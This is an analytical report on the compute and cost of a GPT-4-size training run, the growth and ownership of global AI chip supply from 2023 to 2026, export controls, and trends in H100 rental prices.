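GPT-4 is a convenient yardstick for later models and for the supply of chips, whatever OpenAI actually paid. From here on, a GPT-4-size run means 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate. On H100s in the 16-bit format, at 40 per cent utilisation:

2.1 × 10^25 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 14.8 million H100-hours

This is about 15 million H100-hours, or some 6,800 H100s running for 90 days. Over the same period, the run would need about 9,100 chips at 30 per cent utilisation and about 5,500 at 50 per cent. Patel and Nishball report that AI companies do reach 40 per cent on H100s when they train trillion-parameter models in this format. Huang's estimate was a little higher, at 8,000 chips for 90 days with 15 megawatts of power. *Nvidia Revs AI Engine* reports the company's claim that 2,000 of its next-generation Blackwell GPUs could do the same job with 4 megawatts.

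The leaked passage from 2023 estimated that about 8,192 H100s could repeat the run in 55 days for roughly $21 million, a third of the $63 million for A100s. These figures imply 10.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. The new chip accounts for only part of the saving. An H100 has 3.2 times the peak speed of an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but its assumed rent is twice as high, so at the same utilisation the cost of the run would fall by 37 per cent to $40 million. Raising utilisation to 40 per cent would cut it to about $30 million.

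To get from there to $21 million, a developer would have to use 8-bit numbers for much of the work, because in the 16-bit format the quoted time implies 56 per cent utilisation. By mid-2024, according to Patel and Nishball, some companies were reaching 35 per cent utilisation in the 8-bit format, more than the estimate needed. But in July 2023 both that performance and the $2 rent were projections. MosaicML had just found that moving its own training to H100s saved 18 per cent.

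The fall in the purchase price matters more to who could train such a model. At the 2025 server price of $31,000 per chip, 6,800 H100s cost about $210 million, compared with the $800 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate for GPT-4's cluster. Part of the difference comes from the higher utilisation assumed for the H100s. The largest companies now have much more compute than this. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs every month.

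### How credible the answer was in April 2023

Altman spoke three months before the leak and a year before Stanford's estimate, when nobody outside OpenAI could have reconstructed the cost from chip-hours. But sceptics could compare his figure with a January 2023 estimate by SemiAnalysis, which put the cost of training a trillion-parameter model at about $300 million if it used every parameter to process every token. GPT-4 turned out to cost less because it was a mixture-of-experts model, but the estimate made a cost above $100 million plausible for a model of that size.

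OpenAI's budget provides a more direct check. TweakTown cites figures, published by Fortune in January, that show OpenAI spending $416 million on computing and data in 2022, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other costs. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year, so $100 million would have been about a quarter of its spending on computing and data, a believable share for its most important project. The final run alone, at $63 million to $78 million, would have taken 15 to 19 per cent. Based on the same budget, OpenAI itself is unlikely to have spent much more than half a billion dollars on GPT-4, unless a large part of the work fell in 2021. Microsoft bore most of the cost of the $800 million cluster.

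Altman had some reason to make the number sound large, since a high price discourages competitors and suited his argument at the same event that the era of ever-larger models was ending. But he was confirming a rumoured figure rather than offering his own, and he could have given a much higher one by including the purchase of the hardware. His answer was credible in April 2023 as a statement of what OpenAI had spent on developing GPT-4, and in that sense it is very probably true. It was never usable as a price for the final training run. A competitor who budgeted that amount to build a GPT-4 would have been several hundred million dollars short, unless a cloud company was willing to buy the chips.

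## Chip sales since 2022 and how many organisations could train a model like GPT-4

A training run the size of GPT-4's needs about 6,800 H100s for 90 days. Whether any organisation besides OpenAI could have trained such a model depends on how many AI chips existed and who held them. The companies that design the chips rarely publish how many they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from their revenue, reported prices and occasional remarks by executives.

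### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing hardware every quarter, but doesn't break it down by chip. Epoch AI estimates the breakdown from comments on earnings calls, then divides each chip's revenue by an estimated average price. In the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, for example, Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of compute revenue, of which a few per cent was software and cloud services. About 13 per cent came from the H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, and $11 billion from the first Blackwell chips. That leaves roughly $75 billion for the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory.

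| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75 billion | $28,200 | 2.7 million | 2.7 million |
| H20 | $13 billion | $12,200 | 1.1 million | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell | $11 billion | $37,000 | 0.3 million | 0.7 million |

The last column converts all the chips to H100-equivalents, based on their theoretical peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s and an H20 as only 0.15, so the million or so H20s add little to the total. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, and less accurate for running finished models, which depends more on memory.

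Price is the least certain input. Press reports in 2024 gave prices from $20,000 to $40,000 for an H100, partly because some counted the chip alone and others counted a share of the price of a complete server.

Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to check the results. In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation, called Hopper, for $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwells, not counting China. He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so his figure amounts to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. The Hopper figure is a weaker test of the model, because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's statement. The Blackwell figure is a fairer test, and the model's estimate was 15 per cent too low. In H100-equivalents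 the two errors partly cancel, leaving a shortfall of about 0.85 million, or 5 per cent of all the compute sold by then.

### Google, Amazon and Huawei

The evidence for other makers is weaker. Google designs its own TPUs and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI chips but not how much of it comes from Google. Epoch AI takes the 65 to 70 per cent of that revenue earned from custom processors, subtracts sales to other customers, and estimates that Google bought about $12 billion of TPUs in 2025. It guesses the price per chip by adding up the cost of silicon, memory and packaging and applying a profit margin of around 60 per cent. This gives $12,000 for the newest TPU of 2025, while one research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50 per cent more chips.

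Google is a major producer of AI chips. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5 per cent of the total, and 976,000 for Google, or 22 per cent. AMD, Amazon and Huawei accounted for the rest.

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its own Trainium2 accelerators, based mainly on satellite images of data centres and guesses about the mix of chips inside them. A month later, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted the lower number and published the size of its error, a factor of 1.8. A Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100, so the estimated world total had been too high by around 0.7 million H100 equivalents.

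Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, has no revenue figure to start from, only analysts' estimates. For 2025 these range from 300,000 to 653,000 units of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, while the US Commerce Department put Huawei's entire output at 200,000. Epoch AI uses the high estimate because it is the most detailed, and gives Huawei 530,000 H100-equivalents for the year, with a 90 per cent range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range looks too narrow, because the investment firm Bernstein's figures of 350,000 each for the 910C and the older 910B would come to about 390,000 H100-equivalents.

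Most of the published ranges span a factor of two from bottom to top, or about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI. Errors for different makers should partly cancel in the total, but an error in the assumed price of Nvidia's main chip would not. The count leaves out smaller makers, which probably account for less than 10 per cent of the world's compute. It also doesn't subtract chips that have broken or been scrapped, but sales are growing so fast that old chips hardly affect the total.

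### The stock of compute, 2023 to 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived just after ChatGPT had raised demand for it sharply, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The later rate is consistent with Nvidia's AI sales, which settled at growth of around 70 per cent a year after 2023, multiplied by the 49 per cent annual improvement in the compute that a dollar buys. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI found that they were not statistically significant and might only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

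Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the total stock of AI computing capacity, as distinct from quarterly sales, has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

Epoch AI announced on 8 January 2026 that global AI compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents (the date is from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Its data for Nvidia ended in October, so the figure fits autumn 2025 better than January. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 16 million for the third quarter of 2025 and 20 million for the end of the year.

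Growth figures in the same article imply totals for earlier years. The stock tripled in 2025, so it was about 6.7 million at the end of 2024. Additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024, which implies a stock of about 1.7 million at the end of 2023. The 2023 figure is uncertain because it is a small difference between large rounded numbers. If the stock grew 2.8 times in 2025, the result would be 2.4 million, and if it grew 3.2 times, 1.2 million. A separate count based on Nvidia's revenue and Epoch AI's prices shows that Nvidia alone sold about 1.5 million H100-equivalents between early 2022 and January 2024, so 1.7 million for all makers is believable, but 1.2 million is too low.

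Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $89.0 billion the quarter before and $51.2 billion a year earlier. This includes networking equipment. If compute made up 80 per cent of the revenue and the average chip was a late Blackwell at $43,000, Nvidia sold about 5 million H100-equivalents in three months, as many as in 2022, 2023 and 2024 combined. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists another 2 million H100-equivalents in TPUs for the third quarter, twice as many as in the second.

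The same page says compute capacity grew 2.6 times over the latest year. Applying that rate to the 16 million of September 2025 gives 42 million for September 2026. Assuming that sales grow 2.5 times a year from their late-2025 level gives the same total. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) equates 12 million H100-equivalents at large sites with 27 per cent of deployed compute in July. That implies a total of 44 million, but this figure is harder to use because the 12 million includes sites still under construction. The evidence supports only a rounded estimate of about 40 million.

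Dividing each total by 6,800 gives the number of GPT-4-size runs that the world's chips could in principle have carried out at the same time:

| Date | H100-equivalents sold since 2022 | GPT-4-size runs at once |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.7 million | 250 |
| End of 2024 | 6.7 million | 980 |
| Autumn 2025 (the January 2026 release) | 15 million | 2,200 |
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 2,900 |
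| September 2026 | 40 million | 5,900 |

An error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction would put the figure for the end of 2025 between 2,000 and 4,400. Each run lasts three months, so four times as many models could be trained over a full year.

These numbers rest on the assumption that every accelerator in the world is switched on, connected to thousands of others and free for three months, so they are not a count of possible competitors.

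### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Some of the chips were not yet running, because buyers need weeks or months to install them. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, or 12 million if it took two. This delay alone lowers the number of runs from 2,900 to between 1,800 and 2,400.

Concentrated ownership lowers this number much further. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents, because it has TPUs as well as Nvidia chips.

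Epoch AI estimates who buys Nvidia's chips by combining the company's statements that its largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue with analysts' estimates for each customer. It then compares the result with what the hyperscalers say they spend on buildings and equipment. Estimates for smaller owners can be better than those for the largest ones. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out accelerators, has published how many chips it had and how much power they drew. Epoch AI uses these figures and Nvidia's product mix to estimate that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At typical rents, the chips it had in service would have earned $4.9 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

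If the hyperscalers held 71 per cent of the 20 million, everybody else had 5.8 million. CoreWeave, Elon Musk's company xAI and the carmaker Tesla had about 1.5 million of that, and owners in China had between 1.4 million and 2.7 million, depending on how many chips smugglers brought in. That left 1.5 million to 2.8 million for all other companies, universities and governments, enough for 220 to 410 GPT-4-size runs at once.

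That is still enough for many runs, and most of the chips probably belong to neoclouds that will rent them to anyone. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. By that estimate, those 15 owned an average of at most 57,000 H100-equivalents each. Even a quarter of that would be enough for a GPT-4-size run if the chips were in one place. The number of organisations that owned enough hardware was therefore probably in the dozens by the end of 2025. It must have been far smaller at the end of 2023. Even if the hyperscalers' share was no higher then than in early 2024, everyone else had about 0.6 million H100-equivalents between them, and CoreWeave's whole fleet was 53,000 chips, some of them old.

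Ownership has started to spread again. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia earned $60.1 billion in data-centre revenue from hyperscale customers in the latest quarter and $47.5 billion from other clouds, industry and enterprises. Sales to the second group had almost tripled in a year. Governments have encouraged some of this spread. Nvidia attributed about 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025 to "sovereign AI", meaning projects to build a country's own capacity, though companies own most of the hardware.

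OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from the hyperscalers and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five developers used for all purposes in December 2025, whether they owned it or not:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
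| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI estimate is among the more reliable because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips resembled Nvidia's sales. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wider because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their hardware. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and in mid-2025 about half of Meta's went to choosing posts and advertisements for its users.

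The five companies best able to train a large language model together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the 16 million in operation. Some of the other compute served smaller developers, and much of the rest ran recommendation systems, image and video generators, or existing open models.

### What is left for training

A developer can't put all its chips into training either. OpenAI had enough chips for 15 GPT-4-size runs at the end of 2023, 57 a year later and 256 at the end of 2025. But it used about half of its compute in 2025 to answer users, which leaves enough for 128 runs. Final training runs took under a tenth of its research and development spending on compute in 2024. If that share still held, the compute used to train finished models would be enough for only about 12 runs. Epoch AI says that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out "dozens"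 of runs like GPT-4's at once, whereas dividing a million by the 6,800 needed for a three-month run gives 147. The two estimates agree if each run has to finish in one month, which takes three times as many chips and reduces the number of runs to 49.

The chips that a newcomer might rent are also needed to serve AI companies' customers. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data centre. A GPT-4-size run would take up one forty-fourth of Colossus 1, but a smaller customer looking for that much capacity now has to outbid companies that rent whole data centres. For that customer, the terms on which chips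 are offered matter more than the number sold.

The chips must also be connected. A cluster of 6,800 H100s has some 850 servers on one fast network, usually in one building. A million chips scattered over small offices and university departments would be no use for training such a model. An organisation with 1,000 connected H100s could do the same computation, but it would need 20 months, and its model would be out of date by the time it was finished. The total also includes accelerators poorly suited to training, such as several TPUs that Google designed mainly for running models.

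The network stopped being an obstacle for the large owners early. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre in August 2024, a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, already had 80,000 H100-equivalents, room for 11 GPT-4-size runs, and the record capacity has doubled about every seven months since. Colossus 2, the largest in November 2026, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, room for 220 such runs.

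Skills are harder to count than chips. CoreWeave had enough hardware at the end of 2025 for 125 GPT-4-size runs, but its business is renting it to people who know how to train models. Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for research in September 2025, enough for 17 runs, and uses them mainly for self-driving cars. These companies may lack a reason to train a large language model more than the ability. xAI is an example of how quickly money can buy chips and skills. Musk founded it in 2023, and by September 2024 it was running 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1. Few newcomers have that much money, so its example is little guide to what an ordinary company or a university could do.

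### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced accelerators to China. Nvidia responded to the restrictions with chips that complied with them, which the government later banned. The A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100, were legal until October 2023. The H20 went on sale in February 2024, and the government stopped its sale in April 2025. The government has since approved exports of the H200, but Nvidia had shipped none by January 2026, and it assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China in its forecast for the quarter after October 2026.

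Because of the rules, a Chinese company that wanted to train a large model had to spend almost three times as much on chips as an American one, or find them elsewhere. An H20 cost $12,200 and supplied 0.15 H100-equivalents, so a Chinese buyer paid about $81,000 for the arithmetic that cost an American buyer $28,200. The H20 still sold well because it has plenty of memory and runs finished models much better than you would expect from its speed.

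Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022 amount to about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei added about 710,000 in 2024 and 2025, and its smaller rival Cambricon sold about 135,000 chips, each worth roughly a quarter of an H100. Together these come to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling in 2024 and 2025 may have added another 300,000 to 1.6 million, so Chinese companies could have obtained more Nvidia hardware illegally in those two years than they had bought legally since 2022. All figures for China are uncertain, and a good part of the Huawei estimate depends on a single firm of analysts.

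Even the lowest of these totals, without any smuggled chips, would be enough for about 170 GPT-4-size runs at once. Export controls therefore left China able to train a model like GPT-4, but they limited how many organisations there could try. They limit larger runs more severely, because those need the chips in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, though that would still be 105,000 H100-equivalents. Since 2022, about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. These shares are based on where the chips are, not who uses them. In early 2026, Chinese companies could still legally rent American chips in other countries, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a customer of Oracle.

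### The developers known to have done it

The usual threshold for counting developers that have trained at this scale is 10^25 FLOP, about half of a GPT-4-size run. Public estimates put at least three developers above it by the end of 2023: OpenAI with GPT-4, Google with Gemini Ultra, and Inflection with the predecessor of Inflection-2.5. The count rose to at least four by the end of 2024 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and to at least five by the end of 2025 with xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

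The real number of developers is certainly higher. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that Epoch AI's database, which goes back to 1950, contains 1,102 notable models. About half of them have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. Anthropic is missing from the list above only for this reason. A GPT-4-size run would have occupied 0.6 per cent of its chips for three months at the end of 2025, so it is very unlikely that its best models took less compute than that. Several Chinese developers probably belong on the list as well. But even ten times as many developers would be only 50, compared with the 2,900 GPT-4-size models that the world's chips could have trained at once in late 2025.

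Most of the chips belonged to a handful of owners, who had other uses for them, so the gap between 50 and 2,900 doesn't show that thousands of organisations chose not to train such a model. Sales figures are most useful for judging whether a claimed run was physically possible, but they can no longer rule out a run of this size. The 6,800 chips were 0.4 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2023 and 0.03 per cent two years later. Anyone who says they trained a GPT-4-size model in 2025 could have found the hardware, but total chip sales can't show whether they trained the model.

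The highest estimate of training compute in the database is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 45 GPT-4-size runs, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On the same assumptions, that run would take around 300,000 H100s for 90 days. This was equal to 18 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2023, and three times what OpenAI then had, but less than 1 per cent of the world's AI compute in September 2026. All five developers in the table above had that much compute by the end of 2025, although SpaceXAI would have had to set aside half of its chips. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020, roughly twice as fast as the stock of chips grew over the past year. If both rates continue, the number of frontier runs that the world's chips could support at once will fall by about half each year, while the number of possible GPT-4-size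 runs will keep rising.

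## The rental price of an H100, 2023 to 2026

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but by spring 2026 a one-year H100 contract cost about 20 per cent more per hour than at the end of 2024. Rent depends on demand and on how many chips are free, and in early 2026 demand grew faster than supply. The cost of training a model of GPT-4's size on rented H100s therefore fell for two years and then rose.

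### The fall to $1.70

The longest public record of H100 rental prices is in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which lists three prices. The on-demand price is a posted rate for customers who can stop at any time. The one-year price is for customers who commit to the full term and usually pay a quarter of the bill in advance. The composite price is a weighted average across the market, with more weight on hyperscalers such as Amazon and Microsoft than on smaller clouds. Ranges in the table cover the middle half of the prices SemiAnalysis found.

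| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | not given | $2.65–3.30 |
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

In late 2023, when H100s were scarce, the composite was more than twice the contract price. Customers who could commit for a year and find a provider with spare chips paid about $3 an hour. Two years later, the composite had fallen by 57 per cent and the contract price by 43 per cent, to a midpoint of $1.70 an hour.

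Supply had grown quickly, and many of the new chips belonged to neoclouds. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, these companies undercut one another to keep their chips busy before Nvidia's Blackwell made those chips less attractive. Most people in the industry expected Blackwell to push H100 rents down much further, but there was little room for that. Patel and Nishball estimated in 2025 that an H100 cost a large cloud company $1.42 an hour to own, 28 cents less than a rent of $1.70.

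### The rise in 2026

Contract prices rose instead, to $2.35 in March 2026, and on-demand H100s sold out in February. Much of the new demand came from running finished models. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in a quarter, from $9 billion to over $30 billion, as its coding agent became popular. Open models and image and video generators also needed chips. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023.

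Meanwhile, expensive memory held back supply. SemiAnalysis estimated that in early 2026 the contract prices of two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned planned clusters. Accelerators also contain memory, which Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 made up 63 per cent of their component costs, up from 52 per cent at the start of 2024.

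AI companies were also renewing their contracts, so old chips weren't coming back onto the market. Some renewed at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and a few signed for another four years. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none available. SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges rentals, so it has some interest in making the shortage sound dramatic. Its numbers are less dramatic, since $2.35 was also the middle of the range for a one-year contract in spring 2024.

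Prices jumped again in the spring. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* reports that the H100 price published by Ornn, a company that tracks compute prices, reached a record $2.94 an hour on 25 May, then fell 3 to 9 per cent, to between $2.67 and $2.85. The B200, a Blackwell chip, had risen much more on Ornn's index, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to the investor Tunguz. He links the jumps to releases of new frontier models, but developers release models so often that some jumps would coincide with a release by chance.

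In mid-October, the H100 transaction index that EconoTimes follows was $2.74, up 4.6 per cent in 30 days, and the median advertised rate was $3.53. The latest price, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), is $2.95 on 28 November, up 2.1 per cent in a week. EconoTimes calls this an "implied" price, and it may not belong to the same series as the $2.74.

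Prices may not stay there. In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Brokers then said, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, that some start-ups were looking to sublet rented servers they no longer needed. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic returned chips and SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11, while new limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia could free more capacity for American developers. The rental price of B300s, the newer Blackwell chips, fell 5.7 per cent in the same week that the H100's rose, so a glut could be reaching the newest chips first.

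Demand is also vulnerable to falling prices for model output. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that these prices have plunged this year, partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses use far more AI than before, but growth in their spending has slowed sharply. If the companies renting chips earn less for each token, cloud rents can't rise indefinitely unless better chips and software cut the cost of producing tokens at least as fast.

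### Why the trackers disagree

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which tracks posted prices at 75 providers, lists a median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in November 2026, and a price of $1.79 at Lium, a small provider. The median price for chips reserved for a fixed term was $3.26. Spot customers, whose chips the provider can take back at any moment, paid about 46 per cent less than on-demand customers for GPUs of the H100's generation.

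The choice of provider can affect the price even more than the terms. On-demand prices for the H200 ranged from $2.09 at the small cloud Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure, so the providers an index includes can make it higher or lower. CF Benchmarks, which publishes reference prices for financial products, excludes hyperscalers and may use several quotes from one provider, while SemiAnalysis's composite gives hyperscalers extra weight and uses at most one price per provider each hour. Silicon Data (2025) launched what it called the first daily index of GPU rental prices, using 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and a method for standardising different H100 configurations.

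Posted prices also react slowly. A provider typically sets an on-demand rate and leaves it alone for months, so when demand rises the chips sell out before the rate changes. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the price of one-year contracts rose by 38 per cent, while the SemiAnalysis composite slipped from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite did not reflect the shortage, even though it includes some contract prices. By March much of its stability came from rates at which few customers could get chips.

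Transaction prices are better evidence, but they have their own selection bias. The October transaction figure of $2.74 covers only neoclouds and gives more weight to larger rentals, whereas the $3.53 figure is the median of 36 listings from 34 providers. So the 79-cent gap between them is not a discount that any particular customer received.

Two indexes of the same chip's price can differ. In late May, when Ornn's H100 price reached its record, Silicon Data's rose only modestly, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to these indexes. The guide also reports that Silicon Data's B200 price rose 24 per cent in March, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling on Ornn's index by mid-April unless most of that increase came in the first half of April.

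Disagreements like these will matter more once people trade on the results. Ornn and the exchange operator ICE plan futures contracts on H100 and H200 rents. 吳 (2026) reports in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* that S&P Global started publishing its own daily prices on 1 December 2026. Its 16 prices cover on-demand and interruptible rental of four Nvidia chips, both per hour and per million tokens of output. None is for a fixed-term contract.

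### What a three-month run would pay

A GPT-4-size run needs about 6,800 connected H100s for 90 days. Spot rental is a poor fit because the provider can take chips back, and losing some of them can stop the whole run. On-demand capacity is mostly what providers have left after serving contract customers, and no one would have found thousands of connected H100s that way in the spring of 2026.

A contract of three to six months would suit a run of this kind best. SemiAnalysis tracks these contracts but doesn't publish their prices, so its one-year contract price is the closest public measure. That price is probably too low for a customer who wants the chips for only three months, at least during a shortage. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what cloud companies earn per megawatt of data-centre power under contracts of different lengths. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six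 months brought in about $40 million per megawatt a year. Three-year contracts at another provider, IREN, brought in a little over $20 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million.

SemiAnalysis counts about 24,000 GB300s (B300s sold together with an Nvidia processor) for 50 megawatts, or 480 per megawatt. At that ratio, if all the contracts were for GB300s, the short ones would cost $9.51 per chip-hour and the five-year ones $2.31 to $4.45. The premium for a short commitment looks large, although the contracts surely cover a mix of chips. They also date from different stages of the market, so part of the gap reflects when each customer signed.

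A newcomer could avoid the premium by signing for a year. At $1.70 an hour, 6,800 H100s cost $101 million for the year, and the 90-day training run would account for $25 million of that. The usual 25 per cent advance payment would be about as much as the run costs. The newcomer would still owe $76 million, and would need other work for the chips or someone to sublet them to. SemiAnalysis has heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters, which is easy in a shortage but much harder when rents are falling.

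### The GPT-4-size run at each price

The run takes almost 15 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. Holding that constant isolates the effect of rent:

| Date | Price used | Per H100-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | composite | $6.62 | $98 million |
| Second half of 2023 | one-year contract | $2.98 | $44 million |
| October–December 2024 | one-year contract | $2.00 | $30 million |
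| October 2025 | one-year contract | $1.70 | $25 million |
| March 2026 | one-year contract | $2.35 | $35 million |
| October 2026 | neocloud transactions | $2.74 | $40 million |
| October 2026 | advertised on-demand | $3.53 | $52 million |
| 28 November 2026 | implied price | $2.95 | $44 million |

On one-year contracts alone, the cost fell by 43 per cent in two years, then regained more than half of that drop in five months. The later increase to $40 million or $44 million is less certain because it relies on comparing contract prices with other kinds of price. Still, a developer who waited from late 2025 to late 2026 for cheaper H100s would very probably have paid more, even though the world had more than twice as much AI compute by then.

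Better software would have offset some of the increase. If a developer raised utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent, the run at $2.74 would cost $32 million instead of $40 million. In October 2025 the same run would have cost $25 million at 40 per cent utilisation and $20 million at 50 per cent, so it would still be more expensive than before.

Higher rents also increased what companies could earn by renting out their chips instead of training models on them. If rents had fallen by 28 per cent a year from late 2023, as the formula for amortised cost assumes chip values do, a one-year contract would have cost about $1.33 an hour by March 2026. An owner who trained on H100s that month instead of renting them out gave up $2.35 an hour, about twice the $1.15 that the formula gives for depreciation in 2025. The lower figure may still be right for a company with no customers waiting, but it understates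 the cost of a training run for a cloud company with a queue of them.

### Better chips and higher rents

AI hardware has become much better value when measured by purchase price. Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. This performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 36 to 66 per cent. It grew by only 6 per cent a year until the middle of 2024, when buyers were mostly choosing H100s, then roughly doubled in a year as they switched to Blackwell.

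Epoch AI assumes that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Together with inflation, that made the chip only 25 per cent better value over nearly three years. By the end of 2025, a GB200, the first of the Blackwell chips in the count, delivered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and a GB300 delivered 2.33 times as much.

The GB300 figure overstates the chip's advantage for training. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the number format, and Nvidia improved the GB300 mainly in 4-bit arithmetic, which few developers use to train large models. In 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and costs about $43,000, so its advantage in speed per dollar is only 1.5 times. The figure of 5.88 for Google's TPU v6e is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside customer would pay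 more. The prices also exclude the rest of the server.

The growth in performance per dollar is consistent with the rise in H100 rents. Epoch AI's series tracks what buyers paid for new chips and ends in December 2025, before most of the rise. Rent is the price of an hour on a chip somebody already owns. Better chips lower the rent of older ones if there are enough for customers to switch to, and in early 2026 there weren't. Waits for new Blackwell clusters ran into June and July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before late summer.

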